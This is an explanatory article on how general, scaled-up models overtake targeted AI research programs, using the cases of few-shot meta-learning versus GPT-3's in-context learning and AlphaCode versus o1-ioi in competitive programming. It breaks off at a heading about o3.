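# When targeted research programs are overtaken by incidental capabilities of scale

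## What it means for scale to overtake a research program

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have often spent years engineering a specific ability into their systems, then found that a larger, more broadly trained model had acquired it without being designed to. The best-known case is few-shot learning, the ability to learn a new task or category from a handful of examples. Researchers had built dedicated algorithms for it before large language models, trained only to predict text, began doing it from examples included in their input.

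A targeted research program is sustained work by many researchers to engineer one named ability or safety property, with its own methods and its own benchmarks (standard tests that give competing systems a score). An incidental capability is an ability that a model acquires even though its developers did not design the training to produce it. Scale overtakes a program when a system that does not use the program's methods matches or beats them on the program's own task. This matters to people who work on AI safety because scale may overtake some of their research programs and not others.

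### Pretraining, post-training and scale

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict an enormous body of text or other data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any task. Developers then shape the model's behavior in post-training. They may train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

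Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques built around modern models mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, incidental capabilities are less mysterious than they look, because a system that must predict everything people write gets some practice at everything they write about.

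For years "scale" meant doing more of this first stage, with more computation ("compute" for short), more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. Under what are called scaling laws, a tenfold increase in compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. This is an observed regularity and could break down. It also concerns technical measures such as prediction error, and is little help in predicting when a particular ability will appear.

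In September 2024, the meaning of "scale" widened to include reinforcement learning and the time a model spends on each question. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The accuracy of o1 on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose steadily as either increased. It solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

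Reinforcement learning started as a small part of the bill. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put it at 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, and report a more than tenfold increase between o1 and its successor o3. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains these models) to find out how the returns behave, and fitted this curve:

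$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of held-out problems the model solves after training with compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share it solves at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the method approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. Some flattening is inevitable because a share can't exceed 1, but the best recipe in the main comparison had a ceiling of only 0.61, for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems.

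It is less clear how soon the ceiling matters in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau appears only far beyond most training budgets, and that before then a simple law works, in which each doubling of compute adds a constant amount. In its tests, both this law and the one with a plateau extrapolated reliably in mathematics up to twice the compute, with more scatter in coding and planning. Budgets also limit scaling. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecasts that growth in compute for reasoning training will slow to the overall growth rate of training compute, about fourfold a year. Starting from DeepSeek's 3.75%, two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, with pretraining held constant, would bring it to almost four times the pretraining budget.

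Pretraining also continues to improve models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its base models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The figures cover only one company and one kind of text. Still, it looks unsafe to base a forecast on the assumption that pretraining is finished and only reinforcement learning is left to scale.

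### Sutton's bitter lesson

The classic statement of this pattern is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge of a subject.

He took his evidence from four fields. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Go followed 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, some entrants in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military's research agency, built in knowledge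 of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much more computation, and deep learning later used even more. In computer vision, researchers had treated seeing as a search for edges, cylinder-like shapes or hand-designed local features. Neural networks replaced all of these, with only convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image) and a few other assumptions built in.

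Sutton's explanation starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their compute were constant, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. But vastly more compute becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher who added it, but its benefits later plateau. It can even hold progress back, because it complicates methods in ways that make them harder to scale, and because the time and commitment researchers give to it are taken away from methods that rely on compute. More fundamentally, Sutton argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so no list of human discoveries about space, objects or other agents will ever be complete. He wants researchers to build in only the methods that can make such discoveries, and names search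 and learning as two that seem to scale without limit.

Sutton's argument is historical, with no controlled comparison or count of cases. He also doesn't say how long "the long run" is, and a specialized method that stays ahead for 20 years may have been well worth having. More important here, the winning systems in his examples were also designed for the task. The 1997 chess machine had special hardware and software for chess, and the statistical speech recognizers were built to recognize speech. His examples show general methods beating hand-built knowledge at a task both sides were working on. They do not establish the stronger claim that a model can acquire the ability without anyone aiming at it.

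Sutton doubts that language models fit the lesson neatly. In September 2025, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people use the essay to justify scaling language models up. Sutton agreed that the models use massive computation but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to reach the limits of their data and be superseded by systems that learn from their own experience. Patel objected that a language model could serve as the starting point for such learning. Sutton replied that people could have started from human knowledge in every earlier case too, and that in practice this always turned out badly because they got locked into it. He later played down the lesson as an empirical observation about one 70-year period, which need not apply to the next 70 years.

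By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example. They scaled enormously by absorbing the internet, which is finite. On *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he also corrected a common reading of the essay by saying that researchers still need "fancy algorithms", provided these improve with more computation. His host Sonya Huang asked whether artificially generated training data could get around the limits of human text, and mentioned self-driving cars that had learned mainly in simulation. Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder, answered by asking how many engineers had built the simulator. The disagreement is partly about what counts as human input, on which the 2019 essay gives little guidance.

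Reinforcement learning on checkable answers partly answers Richard Sutton's complaint that purely imitative models can't tell which of their novel outputs are good. He made the complaint in a talk that The Decoder covered in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He exempted systems that have some means of evaluation, including the Go program AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code, which has a language model at its core.

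### Four questions to ask of each case

"Scale beat the specialists" can describe quite different events. Four questions help to separate them:

1. Is the task the same?
2. Is the comparison fair in data and compute?
3. Did the developers really not aim at the ability in training?
4. Did the benchmark fall, or the problem behind it?

The chess researchers show why we need to check what a research program was attempting before we say that scale overtook it. Sutton calls them poor losers for protesting that brute-force search was not how people played. Deep Blue overtook them in 1997 if their goal was to win games, but their protest was reasonable if they wanted to reproduce human thinking about chess, which Deep Blue did not attempt.

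General and specialized systems are hard to compare fairly. On one exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Comparing the last figure with a specialized system's first attempt would mean very little. Training data can also differ, since a general model may have been trained on much of the public internet while the specialists deliberately used a small dataset. Khatri and colleagues found that methods which look better with little compute can be worse with a lot, and they count this as an instance of the bitter lesson. Their results also show how much engineering scaling involves, since using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61. These differences matter to anyone drawing conclusions about which methods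 are better, though not to a user who only wants the task done.

Whether an ability is incidental is a matter of degree. A base model that does something useful after training only on text prediction is near the incidental end, although developers select and filter the text. A reasoning model that improves at law after reinforcement learning on mathematics would be somewhere in the middle. When Khatri and colleagues train a model on about 53,000 mathematics problems and then test it on the AIME, the training is aimed at competition mathematics. OpenAI's training was even more targeted when it trained o1 further on programming to compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Because "scale" now includes reinforcement learning, which developers often aim at the very ability in question, scale can overtake a research program even when the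 ability is not incidental.

Outsiders often cannot tell where on this range a model belongs. Bengio and colleagues note that companies disclose little about their training data. Sutton told Patel that language models are a poor way to do science because nobody really knows what information they had beforehand.

A high test score does not prove that a model has the ability the test was meant to measure. Many models may have been trained on the questions later used to test them, so their scores can reflect memory. Most developers do not track or disclose this problem, known as data contamination. Even without contamination, a high score may not carry over to practical work. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark, which does not show that it can build a working application. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and redefine the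 "real" problem as whatever the newest model still gets wrong. The best protection against both mistakes is to return to the goals that the program's researchers stated before scale overtook their work.

### Why famous defeats are a biased sample

Sutton accurately described his four examples as "some of the most prominent", but choosing prominent examples biases the list. People remember the programs that scale defeated, while a specialized method that keeps working gets little attention and may not even be recognized as specialized. Convolution, for example, is a human idea about images that survived the change to deep learning, yet the essay treats it only as a remnant. A list of well-known upsets will therefore make scale look more dependable than it is. There is also some bias in the other direction, because any list drawn up now leaves out the programs that scale will overtake later.

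Seven cases follow, four about capabilities and three about safety. Some are well-known examples of scale overtaking specialized work. To correct for the bias toward such examples, the others are cases where specialized work was not overtaken or where larger models did worse than smaller ones. The cases are still hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often scale wins.

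## Few-shot learning: from meta-learning algorithms to language models

Neural networks used to need hundreds or thousands of labeled examples to recognize a category reliably, while a person often needs only one. From about 2016, many researchers tried to close this gap with meta-learning, or "learning to learn", which trains a system on many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Two separate results overtook meta-learning in 2020. The first had nothing to do with scale, although people often cite meta-learning as a program that scale made obsolete.

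### The task and its benchmarks

The usual form of the problem is N-way K-shot classification. A system receives a support set, which contains K labeled examples of each of N categories it has never seen, and then has to sort new images, called queries, into those categories. In a 5-way 1-shot task, the support set is five labeled images, one per category, and random guessing scores 20%. A support set and its queries make up one episode, and a method's score is its average accuracy over a thousand or more episodes.

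Most papers tested on the same few datasets. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. miniImageNet contains 100 categories of small color photographs, 600 per category, from the much larger ImageNet collection. By convention, researchers train on 64 of its categories, tune their settings on 16 and test on the last 20. No test category appears in training, but a system can learn from 38,400 labeled photographs in the training categories before it takes a 5-way 1-shot test.

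### Learning to compare and learning to adapt

Matching Networks, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues introduced in 2016 along with miniImageNet, learn to compare images. First, neural networks convert the query and every support image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Next, the method measures how similar the query's embedding is to each support embedding, and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. The prediction is the weighted sum of the support labels:

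$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{NK} a(x, x_i)\, y_i$$

Here $x$ is the query, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th support image and its label, and $a$ is the weight. If the support set has two photographs of a lynx, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, the predicted probability of "lynx" is 0.7.

Vinyals and colleagues also changed how such a system trains. Each training step is an artificial episode with a few categories from the training set and a few images of each, so the network trains on the same task it will be tested on.

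Prototypical Networks, which followed in 2017, simplify the comparison. They average the support embeddings of each category into a single point, the prototype, and favor the category whose prototype is nearest to the query. Suppose the task is to tell two new characters apart from two drawings of each, and the network places drawings on a plane. (Real embeddings have many more dimensions.) The drawings of the first character land at (0, 1) and (2, 1), so its prototype is (1, 1). The drawings of the second land at (3, 2) and (3, 4), so its prototype is (3, 3). A query lands at (2, 1.5). Its squared distance is 1.25 from the first prototype and 3.25 from the second, and the method turns these distances into a probability:

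$$P(\text{first character}) = \frac{e^{-1.25}}{e^{-1.25} + e^{-3.25}} \approx 0.88$$

If the query is the first character, the training error is $-\ln 0.88$, or about 0.13. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce this error. Over many episodes, the network learns to place drawings of the same character closer together and drawings of different characters farther apart.

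Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), also from 2017, trains the network a little more on each new task. It looks for starting parameters from which a few steps of training on a few examples are enough. For each task $i$, the inner update adjusts the shared starting parameters $\theta$ using only the support set:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

$L$ is the error, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. MAML then tests the adjusted parameters $\theta_i'$ on the task's queries. The outer update moves the starting point so as to reduce these errors, summed over a batch of tasks, with its own step size $\beta$:

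$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i')$$

The outer update uses the error after adaptation to change the parameters from which adaptation starts. MAML must therefore compute how a change in $\theta$ would alter the result of the inner update, which requires second derivatives and a lot of computation. The MAML paper also proposed a much faster version that ignores the second derivatives and gives comparable results. After training, a new task needs only the inner update. The method is not specific to images and also works for reinforcement learning.

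### An ordinary classifier catches up

All three methods train on small tasks like the ones they are tested on. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, instead merged the training tasks into one ordinary classification problem. For miniImageNet, this meant telling all 64 training categories apart. They trained a standard image network on this problem, then removed its last layer and froze the rest. For each test episode, they passed the support images through the frozen network and fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the resulting embeddings.

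In a second version they added self-distillation, in which a new network with the same design learns from both the true labels and the first network's predictions. The predictions contain information that the labels lack, for example that a white goat looks more like a brown horse than like an airplane.

The table gives the accuracy Tian and colleagues report on 5-way miniImageNet tasks. ResNet-12 is a 12-layer image network, larger than the 4-layer networks of the early papers. MetaOptNet, the strongest earlier method on this network, is related to MAML and fits a support vector machine, another simple classifier, to each task.

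| Method | Network | 1-shot (%) | 5-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Networks | 4-layer | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| MAML | 4-layer, narrower | 48.7 | 63.1 |
| Prototypical Networks | 4-layer | 49.4 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary classifier | 4-layer | 55.3 | 71.6 |
| MetaOptNet | ResNet-12 | 62.6 | 78.6 |
| Ordinary classifier | ResNet-12 | 62.0 | 79.6 |
| Ordinary classifier with self-distillation | ResNet-12 | 64.8 | 82.1 |

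About half of the difference between MAML's 48.7% and the classifier's 62.0% comes from the classifier's larger network. On 4-layer networks, the ordinary classifier still beat all three classic methods, but another meta-learning method of that size, GCR, beat it with five examples per category, reaching 72.3%. When both used ResNet-12, the ordinary classifier matched MetaOptNet within the margins of error with one example and was a percentage point ahead with five, and it took a clear lead only when self-distillation was added.

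The result was stronger on Meta-Dataset, a more varied collection of ten test sets that includes birds, fungi, traffic signs and quick sketches. The ordinary classifier, trained only on ImageNet categories, averaged 68.0%, compared with 60.9% for the best of seven earlier methods, chosen separately for each test set. It scored below the best earlier method only on aircraft.

Tian and colleagues concluded that few-shot classification depends mostly on a good embedding, which can be learned without meta-learning. An earlier analysis of MAML had hinted at this by finding that its success came mainly from reusing existing features, with little rapid learning of each task. Two other meta-learning methods, TADAM and LEO, already used the same kind of ordinary classification training as a warm-up, and Tian and colleagues found that researchers could stop after that step.

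The classifier used the same images as its rivals and, in the comparison with MetaOptNet, the same network, so it simplified the method without adding scale. This fits the warning in Sutton's lesson against elaborate built-in structure, but doesn't test the lesson's recommendation to use more computation.

It also has limited reach. Merging tasks works because the categories in these benchmarks never overlap. Tian and colleagues denied having refuted meta-learning, and thought MAML might still be better in areas such as reinforcement learning. Meta-learning survives elsewhere, for instance in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data.

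### How much the benchmarks gave away

If few-shot accuracy comes mostly from the embedding, it depends heavily on what the network was trained on before the test. In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) measured this dependence on eight datasets, including Omniglot, miniImageNet, medical scans, music notation and Egyptian symbols. They tested Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and Relation Networks, a method that learns its own measure of similarity. They ran each method with no pretraining, with pretraining on other categories from the same dataset (the standard practice), and with pretraining on a different dataset.

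Pretraining on the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.4 percentage points over no pretraining, while pretraining on a different dataset raised it by 23.8. A user with an unfamiliar kind of image would not get the additional gain of almost 10 points. For example, a hospital with five scans of a rare disease may not have thousands of labeled scans of other diseases from the same machine.

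The average covers large differences between kinds of image. On the handwriting, symbol and music datasets, training on the same dataset added roughly 37 to 46 points, and training on other datasets consistently helped less. On miniImageNet, training on the same dataset added only 10 points, 2 more than training on other datasets. The finding therefore has little effect on the miniImageNet comparison between MAML and the ordinary classifier, and it applies to all the methods in any case. It weakens claims about learning new alphabets from a single drawing much more. In the 5-way 1-shot Omniglot setting, accuracy was 62.3% after training on the same dataset and averaged 43.4% after training on others. The researchers shrank all images to 40 by 40 pixels, so these scores are not comparable with those in older papers.

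In two studies, pretraining worked about as well without labels as with them. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also pretrained without labels, by making several slightly altered copies of each image and training the network to recognize them as the same thing. After further training on each test's support set, this gained 27.7 points on average, compared with 28.0 for pretraining with labels. Both kinds of pretraining used other datasets. In 2020, Tian and colleagues had found that, with five examples per category, embeddings learned from unlabeled images did about as well as those learned from labeled ones.

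### GPT-3 learns from its input

In pretraining, a language model also learns good general-purpose features from large amounts of unlabeled data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. GPT-3 is a transformer, a network design in which each position in a text can draw directly on earlier positions. It was trained only to predict what comes next in a text, using mostly filtered web pages, with some books and Wikipedia.

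At the time, the standard way to apply a language model to a task was fine-tuning, or training it further on thousands of labeled examples of that task. The OpenAI team did not fine-tune GPT-3. To have it translate, they gave it a few English sentences, each followed by its French version, then one more English sentence, and let the model continue the text. In this method, called in-context learning, the model picks up the task from its input, and its parameters stay the same. The input could hold about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for 10 to 100 examples of most tasks. The team also tested the model with one example and with only an instruction.

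To measure the effect of size, the team trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy without examples rose steadily with size, and accuracy with examples rose faster. The difference was clearest on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, where examples helped only the larger models. Presenting the test as a series of fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%, but raised GPT-3's from 76% to 86%.

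Average performance rose smoothly with model size, but performance on some tasks jumped. Arithmetic improved abruptly between the 13-billion-parameter model and the largest, GPT-3. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, every smaller model did about as well as guessing, while GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best system in the hardest round. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that GPT-3 would fail at these tasks.

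When given examples in the input, GPT-3 scored below the specialized systems on some tasks. The table compares these scores with the best earlier results that Brown and colleagues cite.

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3 | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| SuperGLUE | average of eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
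| WiC | whether a word means the same in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| QuAC | answers to questions in a dialogue about a text | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE (high school) | English reading exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP | reading that involves counting and arithmetic | 36.5 | 89.1 |

GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC, one of the tasks in SuperGLUE, however the researchers phrased the question. They suspected that a model that reads only from left to right has trouble comparing two pieces of text or rereading a long passage. Still, on SuperGLUE as a whole, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat BERT-Large, a smaller model that had been fine-tuned on 125,000 examples.

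Memorized test questions could have inflated the results, particularly since a bug had left some test material in the training data. When the team removed every question that overlapped with the training text and scored the models again, most scores barely changed.

Brown and colleagues expected that scaling pure text prediction would eventually reach its limits. They suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images, and developers later added all three.

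### In what sense GPT-3 overtook meta-learning

GPT-3 achieved the larger goal of the meta-learning program, a system that can take on a new task from a handful of examples. It did so across dozens of tasks, whereas a typical meta-learner handled one kind. GPT-3 handled only text, so it could not be tested on the meta-learners' image benchmarks, such as Omniglot and miniImageNet. The systems it matched or beat were fine-tuned language models. OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 model that learned from images and their captions, brought broad pretraining to image recognition.

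A meta-learner on miniImageNet trained on 38,400 labeled images, while GPT-3 trained on hundreds of billions of words. In both cases, "few-shot" describes only the last step, after extensive training on other data. If the aim was a machine that learns from little data overall, as a child seems to, neither approach achieved it.

GPT-3's in-context learning was incidental to its training. Meta-learning researchers had constructed training episodes and rewarded models for learning quickly, but OpenAI did neither with GPT-3. The ability did not surprise OpenAI, because GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of it, answering 4% of the questions in a dataset called Natural Questions. The team built GPT-3 to test whether in-context learning would improve with size, and GPT-3 answered 30% of the questions.

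Brown and colleagues described language models as meta-learners, with pretraining as the slow outer loop, which adjusts the parameters, and reading the examples in the input as the fast inner loop. They placed their work alongside Matching Networks and MAML, and found it closest in structure to RL², a method in which a network adapts to a new task through its internal state, without changing its parameters. They left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or only recognizes one from its training, and used "meta-learning" to cover both.

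In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) thought that this ambiguity undermined the whole description. If the model were learning from the examples, more examples should keep helping, but on SuperGLUE the largest gain came from the first example and later ones added little. Brown's team had described the same results as a steady improvement.

The arithmetic tests seemed even odder to nostalgebraist, because the team had given GPT-3 50 solved problems before each new one. A model that can add learns nothing from the fiftieth example that it couldn't get from the first 49. More plausibly, GPT-3 had learned to add in pretraining, and the examples only showed that the task was addition. The examples would matter more if GPT-3 could work out arbitrary formal systems, including made-up arithmetics in which the symbols have unusual meanings, but nostalgebraist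 saw little reason to expect this of a language model. Nostalgebraist also asked why the paper gave so little space to its most interesting result, in which GPT-3 read the definition of an invented word and then used the word in a sentence.

This objection is strong against the arithmetic evidence but weaker against LAMBADA, where several examples helped and one did not. It also matters less for anyone deciding whether to keep working on few-shot algorithms, since the model is equally useful whether it learned the task or recognized it. nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, but OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3 for that purpose. nostalgebraist later admitted to the assumption but stood by the criticism of the word "meta-learning".

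### Why predicting text produces in-context learning

The dispute is partly about whether a model can learn something truly new in context when its training did not aim at that ability. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* using Omniglot, a standard dataset in meta-learning research. They trained a small transformer on sequences of eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character whose label it had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorizing the labels. Meta-learning researchers normally prevent this by shuffling the labels in every episode.

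To see which strategy the model had learned, the researchers gave it four examples each of two characters it had never seen, arbitrarily labeled 0 and 1, then asked it to label another drawing of one of them. Only a model that used the examples could do better than 50%. A second test used familiar characters and gave no helpful examples, so the model had to rely on what it remembered from training.

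In-context learning appeared only when the training data had two properties together. One was burstiness, meaning that an item appears several times close together and then not for a long time. In the bursty sequences, the character to be labeled had already appeared three times among the eight examples. The other was a large number of rare categories. In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotating and flipping the images raised it to 12,800. It also became stronger when a character could have several labels, or when its drawings varied more.

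Natural language has these properties. The name of a minor official may appear a dozen times in one news story and almost nowhere else. To predict that name, a model benefits much more from looking back at the start of the story than from memorizing it. Words also change their meaning with context, much as labels do in a meta-learner's episodes. Stephanie Chan and colleagues therefore place natural data between the fixed labels of ordinary training and the constantly changing ones of meta-training. Text provides a weaker form of the practice that meta-learning researchers had constructed by hand.

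In these first experiments a model that learned from context did not memorize, and the reverse, yet large language models do both. The researchers got both by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of the item with rank $x$ is

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

The model learned only from context when all characters were equally common ($\alpha = 0$), and only memorized when $\alpha$ was large and a few characters dominated. Near $\alpha = 1$, where the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common, it memorized the common characters and learned the new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow a distribution with $\alpha$ of about 1. The researchers warn that the best value may differ in other training setups.

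Network design also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, never did better than chance on the new characters, even with the same data and number of parameters.

The experiments show that a network can learn labels for things it never saw in training, without any training aimed at that ability. This weakens the suspicion that in-context learning is only recognition, but the models were small and trained on handwriting, so the results do not prove that GPT-3 works the same way. The experiments also qualify the claim that scale produced the ability. In this setup, more compute would not have helped a recurrent network, and a transformer trained on evenly distributed data would have memorized instead. The ability required both the right data and the right architecture, which OpenAI had because it was modeling text with transformers.

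### An ability that can fade

Later work found that in-context learning can disappear again if training continues. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, a paper led by Bryan Chan, explained this with a model that chooses between two predictors for each input. One predictor memorizes and the other copies labels from the context. With $C$ possible labels and $N_x$ training examples of an item, the best memorizing predictor has an avoidable error of roughly

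$$\frac{C-1}{2} \cdot \frac{\ln N_x}{N_x}$$

With ten labels, this falls from about 1.0 after 10 examples to 0.03 after 1,000. The copying predictor doesn't improve like this, because irrelevant examples in the context always cause some error. Copying is therefore better while an item is rare, and memory often becomes better once the item has appeared enough times. This explains why rare categories matter, and also explains the fading, since long training makes rare items familiar.

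Bryan Chan and colleagues saw a similar effect in Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where certain people live. Then they stated in the input that a person lived in the invented city of Kjheergg, and asked where that person lived. The original model always answered Kjheergg, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the city it had memorized. In this tiny test, training on facts weakened the model's use of its input.

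The two strategies also help each other, as Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They followed a two-layer transformer through long training on Omniglot. In-context learning appeared early, then gave way to a hybrid strategy in which the model picked one of the labels in the context but relied on memory to decide which. To tell the strategies apart, the researchers swapped the labels of the two examples in the input. Early in training the model followed the swapped labels, but later it gave the label it had memorized.

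In both strategies, the second layer copied a label from the context to the output. The first layer determined which strategy the model followed, and its role changed during training. When the researchers trained a network on data that required in-context learning, it struggled to learn at all. It learned quickly once they gave it a second layer from a network that had settled on the hybrid strategy. In-context learning had thus emerged partly as a by-product of learning the hybrid strategy, which then replaced it.

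Anyone who relies on an incidental ability therefore has reason to keep testing for it as training continues. The fading was much slower in a 12-layer transformer, where in-context learning had not fully disappeared by the end of the run. Singh and colleagues prevented the fading by changing the training data so that the relevant example in the context was a drawing identical to the query, which made copying as accurate as memory. In-context learning then persisted in both the small and the larger network.

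## Competitive programming: hand-built search and trained reasoning

In programming contests, competitors read a problem, find an algorithm and write a program that must give the right output on every hidden test within a time limit. AlphaCode, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, was the first AI system to do about as well as an average human competitor. It relied on a large search through possible programs, organized by rules its developers had designed.

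### AlphaCode's million programs

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) first trained a transformer on 715 gigabytes of public code. At that stage it could solve very few contest problems, so they fine-tuned it on past problems and their solutions. They also added a test-time strategy, a procedure for generating, checking and selecting a model's answers while it is in use.

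For each problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, the developers put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt. The system ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, about 99%. Thousands could still remain, but AlphaCode was allowed only ten submissions. A second model generated new test inputs, and the system grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. A large group was more likely to be correct because correct programs all give the same outputs, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways.

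Grouping raised the share of validation problems solved from 16.9% to 21.0% with 1,000 programs per problem, and from 31.8% to 34.2% with a million. Li and colleagues also simulated ten contests on Codeforces, a website that hosts competitions and rates the contestants. AlphaCode finished slightly below the middle on average, with an estimated rating of 1238.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system with the same stages as the original AlphaCode, built on the company's much stronger Gemini Pro model. With about 100 programs per problem, it matched the original's performance with a million. The gain came partly from the stronger base model and partly from better training data and a learned scoring model.

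### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

OpenAI built a similar system around its reasoning model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Contestants have ten hours to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Every problem has several subtasks, some of which can be solved with a simpler or slower program. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

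El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describe how the OpenAI team first gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. The resulting system, o1-ioi, then worked through each olympiad problem as follows:

1. The team split the problem into its subtasks and wrote a separate version of the statement for each.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs per subtask.
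3. The model also wrote generators, which produce random test inputs, and validators, which check that an input obeys the subtask's rules. The system collected 256 inputs per subtask, each approved by at least 75% of the validators.
4. The system grouped programs whose outputs matched on all these inputs.
5. It scored each program with a learned scoring function and subtracted points for failed tests. A group's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for every submission already made from that group. The team had tuned these penalties on earlier olympiads.
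6. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest and dropping each one once it was solved.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the human field. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. When the team later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14 without any selection, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model therefore wrote programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection procedure missed many of them.

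The team also measured each addition on Codeforces:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 |
| o1-preview, an earlier version of o1 | 1258 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, without a test-time strategy | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full test-time strategy | 2214 |
| o3, early version | 2724 |

The full o1-ioi system scored 541 rating points higher than o1, with 134 points coming from extra training and 407 from the test-time strategy. Most of the strategy's gain came from its simplest step, discarding programs that failed the public tests.

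### o3 checks its own programs

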